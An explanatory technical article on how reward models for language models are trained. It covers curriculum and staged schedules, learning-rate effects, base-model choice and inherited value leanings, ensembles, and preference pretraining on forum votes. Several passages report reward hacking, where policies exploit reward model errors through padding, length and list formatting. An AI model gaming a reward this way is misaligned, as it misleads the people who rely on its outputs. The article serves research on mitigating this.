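# Staged and curriculum training of reward models, and what it does to their robustness

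## What a reward model is and why the order of its training data can matter

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single numerical score, which should be higher the more people would like the answer. Developers of language models use one because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, and because people cannot judge the millions of answers that a language model produces in training. So developers collect a limited number of human judgements, fit a reward model to them, and then use its scores in place of further human judgements. The language model that they train to raise this score, or whose answers they select by it, is called the policy.

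If the reward model overrates some kind of answer, training will push the policy towards that kind of answer, and the better the training works, the faster this will happen. How the reward model was trained therefore matters a good deal, including which network it started from, which data it was trained on, and in what order. It is not obvious that order should matter, since the examples are the same either way, and sometimes it makes no difference.

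### From preference pairs to a score

A reward model is trained on preference pairs, each made up of two answers to one prompt and a label that marks one as chosen and the other as rejected. Developers usually start with an existing language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with a layer that outputs one number. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) described this standard method in *WorldPM* and used it at Alibaba's Qwen team to build reward models of up to 72 billion parameters.

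Training needs a link between scores and labels. The Bradley-Terry model, a piece of statistics from 1952, supplies one. Write r for the score and m for the margin, the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's. Then

m = r(chosen) − r(rejected)

P(people prefer the chosen answer) = σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

loss = −log σ(m)

The function σ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A margin of zero gives a probability of one half and a loss of 0.69. A margin of 2 gives a probability of 88% and a loss of 0.13. If the model ranks the pair in the wrong order by the same amount, the margin is −2 and the loss is 2.13. Adding ten points to every score does not change the margins, so a single score has no meaning by itself.

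Training lowers the loss in small steps down its slope (gradient descent), and for this loss the size of a step is proportional to 1 − P. The weights therefore change a lot when the model ranks a pair wrongly, and hardly at all when it already ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. The effect of a pair thus depends on what the model has learned before seeing it, so the order of the training data can matter.

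Once the reward model is finished, developers can use it to train the policy with reinforcement learning. In the version Wang and colleagues describe, the policy writes a group of answers to one prompt, the reward model scores them, and the update makes the above-average answers more likely and the below-average ones less likely. A penalty grows with the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's answers have moved from those of the model it started from. Best-of-N is an alternative that takes less compute and leaves the policy unchanged. Developers draw N answers to the prompt, score them all with the reward model, and output the highest-scoring one.

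### Shortcuts, calibration and over-optimisation

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what people value. Length is the standard example. Suppose the chosen answer is the longer one in 70% of the pairs in a data set, because people who take care over an answer tend to write more. A network that only counted words would get 70% of the pairs right, but it would also rank a padded wrong answer above a short correct one.

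A reward model is calibrated if the probabilities its scores imply match how often it is right. A margin of 1.1, for example, implies a probability of 75%. If people agree with the model on only 60% of new pairs with about that margin, it is overconfident there. Accuracy does not measure this, because doubling every score would raise that 75% to 90% without changing how the model ranks any pair. Best-of-N would still pick the same answers, since it uses only the ranking, but reinforcement learning that weighs the raw score against a KL penalty would let the policy move further from the reference policy.

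Over-optimisation begins when the policy's score on the reward model keeps rising while its true quality falls. As an invented example, suppose one in a hundred of a policy's answers is long, confident and wrong, and the reward model scores it above all the others. Such an answer wins about 4% of the time with best-of-4 sampling, 15% with best-of-16, 47% with best-of-64 and 92% with best-of-256. The winning score rises throughout. True quality probably rises too at first, because the best of sixteen answers is usually better than a single answer, but it then falls sharply as the bad answer wins more often. Something similar happens whenever a search runs over a score with a rare, large error.

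The example also shows why ordinary tests can miss this problem. Only about 2% of randomly drawn pairs would contain one of these answers, so a reward model could be accurate and well calibrated on typical pairs and still fail badly under search. Good results on typical pairs are therefore not enough to show that a training schedule makes a reward model more robust.

### Schedules, and whether they help

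Mixed training draws from all the data in random order. Staged training uses two or more data sets or objectives in sequence. A curriculum orders examples by difficulty, usually from easy to hard. Isolating the effect of order requires comparing a staged or curriculum schedule with mixed training on exactly the same data, which most published comparisons do not do.

*Curriculum Learning* (Bengio, Louradour and colleagues, 2009) named the approach and formally defined a curriculum as a sequence of training distributions that grow more varied, never reduce an example's weight, and end at the target distribution. In the paper's best-known experiment, a small network learned to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart. It did best when it spent the first half of the 256 allowed passes on squares, circles and equilateral triangles, then moved to the general shapes. Because the curriculum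 network had seen more examples, which might have explained its advantage, Bengio and colleagues also trained a control on both sets together from the start. The control did worse, which is good evidence against that explanation. But the curriculum network finished on the target shapes alone, while the control still had the easy shapes in the mix at the end, so the gain might come from ending on the target shapes as much as from starting with the easy ones.

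*Sentence Encoders on STILTs* (Phang, Févry and Bowman, 2018) is an early example of staged training for language models. It added a stage between the general pretraining of BERT, a language encoder from Google, and its fine-tuning on a target task. With intermediate tasks chosen to suit each target, the score on GLUE, a suite of nine language tasks, rose from 80.4 to 81.8. This shows that an extra stage can help, but the stage also added several hundred thousand labelled examples, so the comparison can't show whether the gain came from the order of training or the additional data. A poorly chosen intermediate task lowered scores. Training BERT to spot sentences with swapped words reduced its average on the development set from 80.8 to 77.4.

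In the largest controlled test of curricula, *When Do Curricula Work?*, Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020) trained over 25,000 image classifiers. They varied how fast the pool of training images grew, using 180 pacing rules, and whether easy, hard or randomly picked images entered first. The random order was a control that kept the growing pool but removed the sorting. With ordinary training times, none of the three orders beat plain mixed training once the baseline had as many tries as the schedules. Easy-first training did win when they cut the run from 17,600 steps to 1,760 or 352, and when they scrambled 20% to 80% of the training labels.

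Both exceptions could matter for reward models, which are trained briefly on noisy human labels. But the noisy-label result has less to do with order, because at 20% and 60% noise the best schedules effectively filtered out the mislabelled images. One could filter the data in the same way and then shuffle it. Bengio and colleagues reported an early example of this benefit from filtering, with no ordering involved. Their linear classifier had an error rate of 16.3% when trained only on cleaner examples and 17.1% when the noisy ones were included.

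Newer tests on language models have not settled the question. In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models on synthetic arithmetic and logic puzzles whose difficulty they could set exactly, using the same number of updates for every schedule. No schedule consistently beat random order, in either supervised or reinforcement learning. On the longest arithmetic chains, for instance, a one-billion-parameter Llama model got 3% correct before training, 27% after training in random order and 28% after training from easy to hard.

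In *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found much larger effects from reordering a fixed set of 20,000 maths problems. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model solved 62.5% of a set of school word problems after training in random order, 60.4% when the problems with the fewest reasoning steps came first, and 70.9% when those with the most steps came first. However, no order was consistently best across models and tasks. Models trained from easy to hard were also more cautious, and those trained from hard to easy were more confident, which bears on calibration.

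Differences of this size could be noise. Each score rests on 512 problems, which gives a sampling error of about two percentage points, and the best of dozens of schedules will nearly always appear to show an improvement. *The Free-Recipe Limit* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem directly in 761 maths fine-tuning runs. The largest effect of order in the search was 0.062 in accuracy, well above the noise estimated from three random seeds, but two repeats of the identical comparison gave 0.010 and −0.015.

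Some evidence from pretraining, where a model trains on each text once, suggests that order does matter. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) found that sorting the same text samples by simple linguistic scores made training more stable in small models. Reversing the order lost much of the gain in accuracy, which is hard to explain if order is irrelevant. The stability differences had narrowed in models with 410 million parameters. Sorting also changed when the model trained on code, web text or medical abstracts, so difficulty may not be the cause. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) reports that a subset of pretraining data gave better results in curriculum order than shuffled. That subset was the data the curriculum run had used by its best checkpoint, so the comparison favors the curriculum run.

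So the order of the training data seems to make no difference in some settings and a fair amount of difference in others. An example small enough to work by hand shows how both can be true.

### Two pairs, two orders

Let the reward have just two weights:

reward = w_L × length + w_C × correctness

Both weights start at 0 and the step size is 1. In pair A, the chosen answer is 2 units longer than the rejected one and 1 unit more correct, so the differences are (2, 1). In pair B, the chosen answer is 1 unit shorter and 1 unit more correct, so the differences are (−1, 1). Each gradient step on a pair adds (1 − P) times that pair's differences to the weights.

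If the model trains on pair A first, the margin is 0, P is 0.5, and the weights become (1, 0.5). On pair B these weights give a margin of −1 + 0.5 = −0.5, so the model ranks the two responses in the wrong order. P is 0.38, the step is 0.62 × (−1, 1), and the weights end at (0.38, 1.12).

If the model trains on pair B first, the weights become (−0.5, 0.5). Pair A then has a margin of −1 + 0.5 = −0.5, so the step is 0.62 × (2, 1) and the weights end at (0.74, 1.12).

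| Order | w_L | w_C | Margin on A | Margin on B | Extra length that makes up for one unit of correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.38 | 1.12 | 1.88 | 0.74 | 3.0 units |
| B, then A | 0.74 | 1.12 | 2.61 | 0.38 | 1.5 units |

The two reward models were trained on the same data for the same number of steps, but the one that saw pair A last puts twice as much weight on length. Both rank both pairs correctly, so accuracy on these pairs doesn't reveal the difference. Training a policy against each could reveal it very quickly, because the policy trained against the model that saw pair A last needs only half as much padding to make up for a lost unit of correctness.

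If training continues with repeated passes over both pairs, the length weights from the two orders move closer together. They are 0.29 and 0.54 after the second pass, and 0.26 and 0.44 after the third. With small steps, we can calculate their shared limit. When w_C is large, 1 − P is close to e^(−m), so pair A pushes the length weight up with strength 2e^(−2w_L − w_C) and pair B pushes it down with strength e^(w_L − w_C). These balance when e^(3w_L) = 2, which gives w_L = ln(2)/3, or about 0.23. Both pairs keep pushing w_C up, so it grows without bound while the length weight settles at 0.23. The direction of the weights therefore tends to (0, 1), which represents correctness alone, whichever order was used in the first pass.

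Reaching this eventual result takes many steps, because the correctness weight grows only like the logarithm of the number of steps. It also requires both pairs to stay in the data. If training had moved from A to B and never gone back, the weights would have ranked pair A the wrong way round within fifty further steps.

### What real training does differently

Chen and colleagues generalise the long-run result. For a linear learner, order stops mattering if training converges and the data are consistent. They add an informal third condition, that the learner has enough capacity to fit all the data at once. They interpret any measured effect of order by asking which condition failed. All three conditions are doubtful for a reward model.

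One reason order can matter is that reward model training is short. Wang and colleagues made a single pass over about 15 million pairs, and the toy example still shows a large gap after one or two passes. The short runs of Wu and colleagues also suggest that order matters when training is brief. But Chen and colleagues saw the advantage of one order over another change sign three times within a single run, so a comparison made at one stopping point may not hold at another.

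Forgetting is better documented. Chen and colleagues trained one model on two mathematical skills in sequence and another on both interleaved. The sequentially trained model's accuracy across the two skills was 0.048 lower, and 76% of that gap came from the skill it learned first, so testing only the second skill would have missed most of the damage. The analogous mistake with a reward model would be to train it on general preferences, then on safety preferences, and test only safety.

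Training data can also contain conflicting examples. Chen and colleagues split a maths data set at random and wrote the answers in each half in a different format, with the two formats incompatible but equally correct. Training on the halves in sequence rather than interleaved had no measurable effect on how well the model solved the problems, but it had a large effect on which format the model used. The share of answers in a given format shifted by 0.27 and 0.44 in two data sets, compared with 0.005 when the halves did not conflict. Preference data surely contain more such conflicts, since some people like long answers and others like short ones, and neither group is mistaken. If the result carries over to reward models, the order of the data would affect whose preferences the model reflects, and overall accuracy might not reveal this.

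The loss of a deep network is also non-convex, meaning that it has many separate low points, and training can settle in different ones depending on the route. This can't happen in the toy example, where the loss slopes only one way. Bengio and colleagues proposed that curricula help because easy data first show the network the broad shape of the problem and steer it towards a better low point. Their evidence was that networks trained with and without the curriculum both stopped improving on the target shapes, but at different levels of error. The starting point can affect the result for much the same reason. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that reward models keep leanings of the language model they were built from, even after preference training.

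Finally, Wu and colleagues found that networks trained without a curriculum learned images in much the same order across runs and similar architectures, based on when each image was learned for good. Showing hard images first changed this order, but showing easy images first barely did. The experiment did not test reward models, but it suggests a possible problem for them. Length and formatting are easy to learn from almost any pair, so a reward model may learn to rely on them early whatever the schedule. An easy-to-hard curriculum could reinforce that reliance if the "easy" pairs are the ones that a shortcut gets right.

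### The learning rate and the data that come last

The learning rate sets the size of each training step, and developers normally shrink it as training goes on. In *Straight to Zero*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) found that reducing it linearly to zero beat the other schedules they tried for language models, because small late steps average out the noise in individual batches. But the model also learns less from each batch when the steps are small, and many data schedules put the best data at the end, when the steps are smallest.

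With the same two pairs, shrinking the step reverses the effect of order. If the first step stays at 1 and the second is cut to 0.1, training on A, then B gives weights of (0.94, 0.56), and B, then A gives (−0.38, 0.56). The length weight is now higher when pair A comes first, whereas with equal steps it was higher when A came last. Each model also ranks its last pair wrongly.

Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, showed that something like this happens at scale. They trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens (word pieces) of web text, either shuffled or sorted so that the best text came last. At a constant learning rate, the sorted order gave a clearly lower loss on held-out text. When the learning rate decayed as usual, this advantage largely disappeared, and it shrank further with longer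 or deeper decay. On the four benchmarks they considered most reliable, models trained with decay averaged 46.2 on shuffled data and 45.5 on sorted data. They then held the rate constant and averaged the last few checkpoints, which removes noise without shrinking the steps. The models now scored 45.3 with shuffled data and 47.0 with sorted data. A milder decay, to about a third of the peak rate, also recovered much of the benefit.

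This may explain some of the disappointing results for curricula, since many of those experiments used a learning-rate schedule that others had tuned for shuffled data. It does not explain all of them. Wu and colleagues found that random order did as well as either sorted order in a setup where the easy images stay in the pool to the end.

*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) extends the result to data that arrive in stages, using over 250 runs with fixed budgets of general web text and mathematical text. When the learning rate fell throughout training, the model did better on mathematics if the mathematical text was introduced earlier, mixed with web text. At a constant rate, it did best when all the mathematical text was saved for a final stage with no web text. The best results overall came from keeping the rate high after the mathematical text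 was introduced and starting the decay late. Across 19 sweeps, the best decay took up the last 10% to 40% of the period in which that text was used.

Other groups have found the same interaction. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) describes placing a block of high-quality data at different points of a run. When the learning rate dropped in one sharp step, the best place for the block was just before the drop. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes raising the share of curated text over the final tenth of training. This scored slightly below plain training under a cosine schedule, which lowers the rate gradually over the whole run. It gave the best score of the four configurations under a schedule that holds the rate steady and decays it only in that final tenth. That result conflicts a little with the advice to start the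 decay well after the new data enter, but the comparison didn't include a later decay, and raising the share of curated text at the end may also have raised its total amount.

All of these experiments trained language models to predict text, and none trained a reward model. The mechanism ought to carry over, since a gradient step on a preference pair scales with the learning rate like any other. Its effect depends on whether the stages share one training run. If a developer puts a small set of carefully checked preference pairs at the end of one continuous run, those pairs get the smallest steps. If the developer starts a second run on them, with its own learning rate, they get full-sized steps, and the main risk becomes forgetting what the model learned earlier. Phang and colleagues used the second procedure, with a fresh optimizer for each phase. Both procedures count as staged training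 with the good data last, but there is little reason to expect them to produce the same reward model.

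## Choosing the language model to start from

A reward model starts from a language model that has already learned from far more text than any preference data set contains, so the longest stage of training is over before preference training begins. Developers rarely redo that stage. Instead, they choose an existing model, deciding how far along in its own training it should be, which family it should come from, how large it should be, and whether the policy should start from the same checkpoint.

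### Checkpoint, family and size

A pretrained model has only learned to predict text. An instruction-tuned model has also been trained to answer requests, usually beginning with supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate good answers. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from several checkpoints derived from one pretrained model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. All were trained on the same roughly 9,000 preference pairs. The table gives the accuracy of some of them on RewardBench, a common test of whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher.

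| Starting model | Training since pretraining | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | none | 53.7 | 64.7 | 79.1 | 72.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | supervised fine-tuning | 70.8 | 84.9 | 85.8 | 84.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B DPO | the same, then preference optimisation | 69.1 | 82.3 | 80.1 | 81.6 |
| Tulu 3 8B | the same, then reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 65.6 | 83.5 | 78.5 | 80.2 |
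| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Meta's own instruction tuning | 68.2 | 84.6 | 84.7 | 83.2 |

Supervised fine-tuning adds 11 points, mostly on safety and hard chat questions. On easy chat questions, the pretrained model already scores 94%. The next two stages lower the overall score by four points, and the reasoning score ends slightly below where it started, so adding training stages before the preference data does not always help. The evidence for this drop comes from a single series of checkpoints, because few developers publish intermediate ones, and Ahrabian and colleagues have no firm explanation for the drop.

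They also compared 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10 billion parameters, tuning the learning rate separately for each. Llama 3 models were the default choice at the time, used in more than half of the top 30 entries on RewardBench. The best alternative of similar size beat them by 3% to 14%, and Google's Gemma 2 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 performed consistently well. However, with only 9,000 training pairs, most of the ability has to come from the starting model, so the differences might shrink with more data.

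*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) sets a harder test, in which the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four. An 8-billion-parameter reward model that the developer Skywork based on Llama 3.1 scores 84.1, and one from the same series based on Qwen3 8B scores 78.4. Five smaller models in the series score between 61 and 76, although Skywork trained them on the same preference data as the Llama 8B one, according to *PoEM* (2026). So size helps, but an average score can hide differences between subjects. In Malik and colleagues' own training runs, reward models based on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct beat even those based on 70-billion-parameter Llama models at maths, a subject in which Qwen models are already strong.

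### A lean that accuracy does not measure

Two reward models can get similar scores on a benchmark and still disagree where the preference data offer little guidance. Christian and colleagues looked for such disagreements with a method called exhaustive token search. They fix a prompt, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and have the reward model score every token in its vocabulary as a complete answer. They then sort the tokens by score, so the top token is certain to be the highest-scoring one-token answer. In earlier work with this method, the group compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The one based on Gemma gave its top scores to variants of "Love", while the one based on Llama gave them to variants of "Freedom".

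To test whether this pattern was general, they took ten public reward models that rank high on RewardBench, four based on Gemma 2 and six on Llama 3. They wrote 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing in the world and half for the worst. They scored only words from two dictionaries that psychologists use to code values, because scoring the full vocabulary for every model and prompt would have taken too much computing. One dictionary separates agency, meaning individual goals ("success", "skills"), from communion, meaning relationships ("love", "friends").

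On the best-thing prompts, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On the worst-thing prompts the pattern reversed, which suggests that the models were not merely giving high scores to certain words whatever the question. The effect was medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. It also appeared at the very top of the ranking, which is where a policy under training ends up. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens in the two families' shared vocabulary, the Gemma-based models had on average five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models had 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

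The second dictionary, which covers moral foundations such as care and authority, gave less clear results. On the best-thing prompts, words for authority and fairness ranked higher with Llama, and words for care, loyalty and sanctity ranked higher with Gemma. Only the difference on care clearly reversed when the question was reversed.

Neither "freedom" nor "love" is a wrong answer, but the base model, rather than anyone's choice, determined which one the reward model scored higher. Developers collect preference data so that people's judgements will determine what the reward model scores highly.

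### Tracing the lean to pretraining

The same split appears in the language models before any reward modelling. Christian and colleagues ranked 82 nouns by their probability as answers in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. Agency words again ranked higher in Llama and communion words higher in Gemma, and the pattern reversed on the worst-thing prompts. This held for both the instruction-tuned versions and the versions with only pretraining.

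They also expressed the difference between two language models as a reward. Suppose reinforcement learning with a KL penalty turns a model that gives an answer probability p into one that gives it probability q. If the training reaches its optimum, q is proportional to p × e^(βr), where r is the reward and β grows as the penalty gets weaker. Solving for the reward gives

r = (log q − log p) / β + a constant for each prompt

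Any two language models therefore imply a reward, namely the one that would turn the first into the second. The raw log ratio is a poor guide to it, however, because it can be enormous for junk tokens that neither model would ever output. A token whose probability rises from 10^(−12) to 10^(−9) has a log ratio of 6.9, while an answer that rises from 10% to 60% has one of only 1.8. The remedy is to weight the ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

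score = ½ (p + q) × (log q − log p)

The junk token now scores about 0.000000003 and the real answer 0.63. To test the measure, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma to answer with ten words about authority. All ten had the highest scores when the prompt format matched the one used in fine-tuning.

When the 85,517 tokens shared by Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B are ranked by score for the step from Gemma to Llama, "Freedom" comes first and "Love" comes second to last, just ahead of a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Gemma 2 model with a Llama 3 model, at sizes from 1 to 70 billion parameters. The gap mostly grew with size, so choosing a bigger model from the same family is unlikely to remove the lean.

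### How much preference data it takes to remove it

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned versions of the two small models, with identical data and settings. Each run made two passes over its data. They saved a copy every 1,000 steps and searched the whole vocabulary on each one. In a run on 77,000 Skywork pairs, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the first saved copy and narrowed over the next few. It leveled off about a third of the way through the run, still well above zero. Scores for individual words moved in the hoped-for direction. "Choice" rose and "neighbors" fell in the Gemma-based model, while "families" rose and "accuracy" fell in the Llama-based one.

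In separate runs on 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, the gap between Llama and Gemma shrank with more data, and the source of the data made little difference. It took roughly 100,000 pairs to mitigate the gap, far more than many careful human-labelled sets contain. Every run made two passes over its data, so the larger runs also had more updates, and the smaller gap could have come from more pairs, longer training or both.

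The gap stops shrinking early within one run, yet longer runs on more data end with a smaller gap, which is a little puzzling. A learning rate that falls during training could cause this, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

Other base models can keep their lean even after training on more than 100,000 pairs. Reward models based on Qwen 2.5 3B lean towards communion even more strongly than Gemma-based ones. Their gap did not narrow during the run on 77,000 pairs, and it was still there with 106,000. Another group trained Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models on more than 630,000 pairs, and a striking gap remained between them. The group's regulariser, an extra term in the loss that preserves the model's ability to generate text, may also have preserved the lean.

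It is hard to say how much this matters in practice. One-word answers are unusual inputs for reward models, which normally score paragraphs, although the group's earlier searches over somewhat longer answers found similar patterns. The controlled runs used models of only 2 to 3 billion parameters and tracked only one pair of values. Christian and colleagues did not train a policy against these reward models, so the effect on a finished assistant is unknown.

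### Ensembles from different pretraining runs

If each base model brings its own errors, averaging reward models built on different base models might cancel them. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how different the members of such an ensemble need to be. They pretrained T5, a Google language model, five times from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the sample of text. For each task, they then fine-tuned every pretrained model with five further seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size.

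The 25 reward models performed almost equally well on ordinary test pairs. At the largest size, they averaged 71.4% accuracy on summaries of Reddit posts, with a standard deviation of 0.8. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of the same 16 answers, they chose different answers more than half the time. Reward models from the same pretraining run shared errors and overrated each other's picks.

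An ensemble of reward models built from five separate pretraining runs did better than an ensemble of five fine-tuning runs from one pretrained model. When used for best-of-N selection of summaries, the pretraining ensemble beat the starting policy's output 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for the fine-tuning ensemble and 85.3% for a single reward model, as judged by a larger reward model. Over-optimisation under reinforcement learning was also rarest with the pretraining ensemble.

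Reward hacking did not disappear, though. In the preference data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both the chosen and the rejected answers were lists. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries also doubled in length. Every reward model in the ensemble gave these changes higher scores, so averaging the scores could not correct them.

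*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains this limit by proving that a policy trained on an ensemble converges on the policy that suits the ensemble's mean reward. Adding members averages out their independent errors but leaves any bias they share. Mixing Gemma with Llama should therefore dilute the biases that differ between them, but not a preference for lists that both have learned.

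Shared preference data may also make reward models from different families score answers similarly. In *PoEM*, a weighted mix of Skywork's five smaller reward models, three based on Qwen and two on Llama, explained 87% of the variation in the Llama 8B model's scores for answers to the same prompt. A mix of nine reward models from other groups explained 55%, but some of those nine were much weaker, which may account for part of the gap. The base model's family still seems to matter. The mix of policies that best imitated a policy trained with the 8B reward model relied mostly on the one trained with the Llama 3B reward model, even though the Qwen 4B reward model is larger and slightly more accurate. An ensemble meant to catch errors probably needs members with different preference data as well as different base models.

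### Starting from the policy's own checkpoint

Results from Malik and colleagues favor taking the reward model and the policy from the same lineage. They used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train a supervised fine-tuned Tulu 3 8B policy with each of 17 reward models. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before PPO. Reward models with a matching lineage and matching training prompts raised that average to about 60, whether they scored 50 or 68 on the benchmark. Reward models based on Llama 3.1 Instruct often failed to improve the policy, including some with top benchmark scores. Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct descend from the same pretrained model, so sharing a pretraining run is evidently not enough.

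Malik and colleagues saw no such problem with best-of-N. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the results of picking the best of 16 answers. One possible cause of the PPO failure is the scale of the reward scores, which affects PPO but not best-of-N. The failure persisted when they lowered the penalty coefficient from 0.05 to 0.0325, but that range is too narrow to rule this explanation out.

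*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025), however, shows that a reward model from a different family than the policy can work. A Llama 3.1 8B Instruct policy rose from 23.7 to 50.0 on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, when trained against Skywork's Llama-based 8B reward model, and to 48.6 with a 7B reward model from the unrelated InternLM2 family. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, the policy rose from 42.3 to 45.3 with InternLM2 but fell to 39.8 with Skywork. The reward models also differ in their training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of lineage.

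Starting the reward model from the same lineage as the policy may also have a drawback. The KL penalty already keeps the policy close to its base model, including that model's leanings. If the reward model inherits the same leanings, the reward reinforces them instead of correcting them.

### Reward models that write critiques

The best starting point also depends on how the reward model produces its score. A generative reward model writes a critique of the answers before giving a score, and developers can train it by reinforcement learning. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) first trained one this way from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an ordinary instruction-tuned model. It scored 72.5% on RM-Bench, which pits correct answers against subtly wrong ones, and 53.4%, little better than chance, on JudgeBench, a harder test of the same kind. When they used the same preference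 data but started from Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super 49B, which has had extra training in reasoning, the scores were 82.7% and 75.1%.

The Llama model was not a poor base in general, since it reached 78.5% and 68.9% as a conventional reward model trained on the same data. A plausible explanation is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does some of the time, so it can do little for a model that seldom reasons its way to a correct verdict. The Nemotron model is a pruned and distilled descendant of the same Llama model, so reasoning training is not the only difference between them. But the gap was widest where reasoning matters, with 73.5% against 45.9% on JudgeBench's reasoning problems, and there was no gap on safety.

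### Checks before fixing the base

A developer can shortlist base models before training anything. Ahrabian and colleagues found that four benchmark results (two for coding, one for safety and one for following instructions), combined with the parameter count, identified the best base models more reliably than any single benchmark. The developer then needs to do trial runs of the shortlisted models on their own preference data, tuning the learning rate separately for each model and breaking down the results by subject.

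The developer can also check for leanings early by comparing the candidates' log probabilities on a few open questions that matter for the product, which takes very little compute. Token search on the trial reward models will then show which differences survive training, and with fewer than 100,000 preference pairs, the developer should expect some to survive. Pairs written specifically about the disputed values might remove a lean more cheaply than general ones, but Christian and colleagues didn't test this, since they varied only the source and amount of general preference data.

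The final test of candidate reward models should match their intended use. Benchmark accuracy is a fair guide for best-of-N. For reinforcement learning, briefly training a policy against each finalist is safer, and one finalist should start from the policy's own checkpoint. Those runs should track the length of the policy's answers and the share formatted as lists, since a rise in either can reveal an error that all the candidates share.

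## Pretraining on large collections of public votes

Developers usually have far fewer careful human judgements than a reward model could use. Christian and colleagues needed roughly 100,000 preference pairs to mitigate a bias inherited from the base model, and a carefully labelled set may hold only 7,000. Public forums offer a cheap supplement because their users have already voted on millions of answers to each other's questions. In preference pretraining, developers turn those votes into preference pairs and train the reward model on them first. They then fine-tune it on the target preferences, a smaller set that reflects what they want from the policy.

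Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic proposed this extra stage in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) to improve sample efficiency, that is, to reach a given accuracy with fewer target pairs. Wang and colleagues at Qwen later scaled the method to 15 million pairs and 72 billion parameters with WorldPM.

### From votes to preference pairs

Both projects rely mainly on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites on subjects from programming to physics. The question serves as the prompt. The developer picks two of its answers and labels the one with more votes as chosen. The developer discards questions with a single answer and pairs of answers with equal votes. This removes a large part of the site, because most questions have only one answer and many answers have no votes.

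The developer also has to decide how large a difference in votes should count. Askell and colleagues gave each answer a score of log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, with one extra point if the person who asked had accepted the answer. They paired two answers only if their scores differed. Answers with 3 and 4 upvotes do not form a pair because both score 2, and neither do answers with 100 and 120 upvotes, which both score 7. The gap needed to form a pair therefore grows with the vote totals. Wang and colleagues simply subtracted downvotes from upvotes, counted acceptance as one more upvote, and formed a pair whenever the results differed.

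To check whether narrow vote gaps give bad labels, they trained separate reward models on pairs with gaps of 1–2, 3–5, 6–10, and 11 or more votes. Accuracy on RewardBench was 79.9% with the narrowest gap and 85.2% with the widest, but on RM-Bench it fell from 75.2% to 71.1%. On three other benchmarks the results differed by less than three points, with no clear direction. They concluded that the gap does not matter. The evidence is more mixed than that, but it gives no good reason to discard the narrow-gap pairs, which are plentiful. Vote totals also depend on how early someone posted an answer and how many people saw it, so a wide gap may not reflect a large difference in quality.

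Askell and colleagues also used data from Reddit and Wikipedia. They paired Reddit comment threads that were identical up to the last comment, and labelled the thread whose last comment had more upvotes as chosen. They used a hand-picked list of forums and left out one where users judge each other's conduct, because it overlapped with one of their test sets. Wikipedia has no votes, so they used its edit history. Whenever an editor had reverted suspected vandalism, they paired the damaged section with the restored one and labelled the restored one as chosen. They ended up with 5.8 million training pairs from Stack Exchange, 1.1 million from Reddit and 1.4 million from Wikipedia.

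### Which votes to trust

The choice of forum matters more than the vote gap. Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums and measured its accuracy on five benchmarks. The first column of results shows accuracy on people's choices between chatbot answers, and the second shows accuracy on questions with a verifiable answer.

| Training pairs | Human choices | Verifiable answers | RMB | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
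|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 55.1 | 59.4 | 59.5 | 77.0 | 60.7 |
| Quora | 60.2 | 57.7 | 66.1 | 69.0 | 60.9 |
| Quora, filtered | 62.2 | 62.9 | 76.1 | 85.4 | 74.4 |
| Stack Exchange | 62.8 | 62.1 | 76.7 | 84.4 | 72.5 |
| Stack Exchange, filtered | 63.5 | 64.1 | 76.3 | 84.9 | 73.5 |
| Stack Exchange, maths only | 62.9 | 62.0 | 75.0 | 83.3 | 75.0 |

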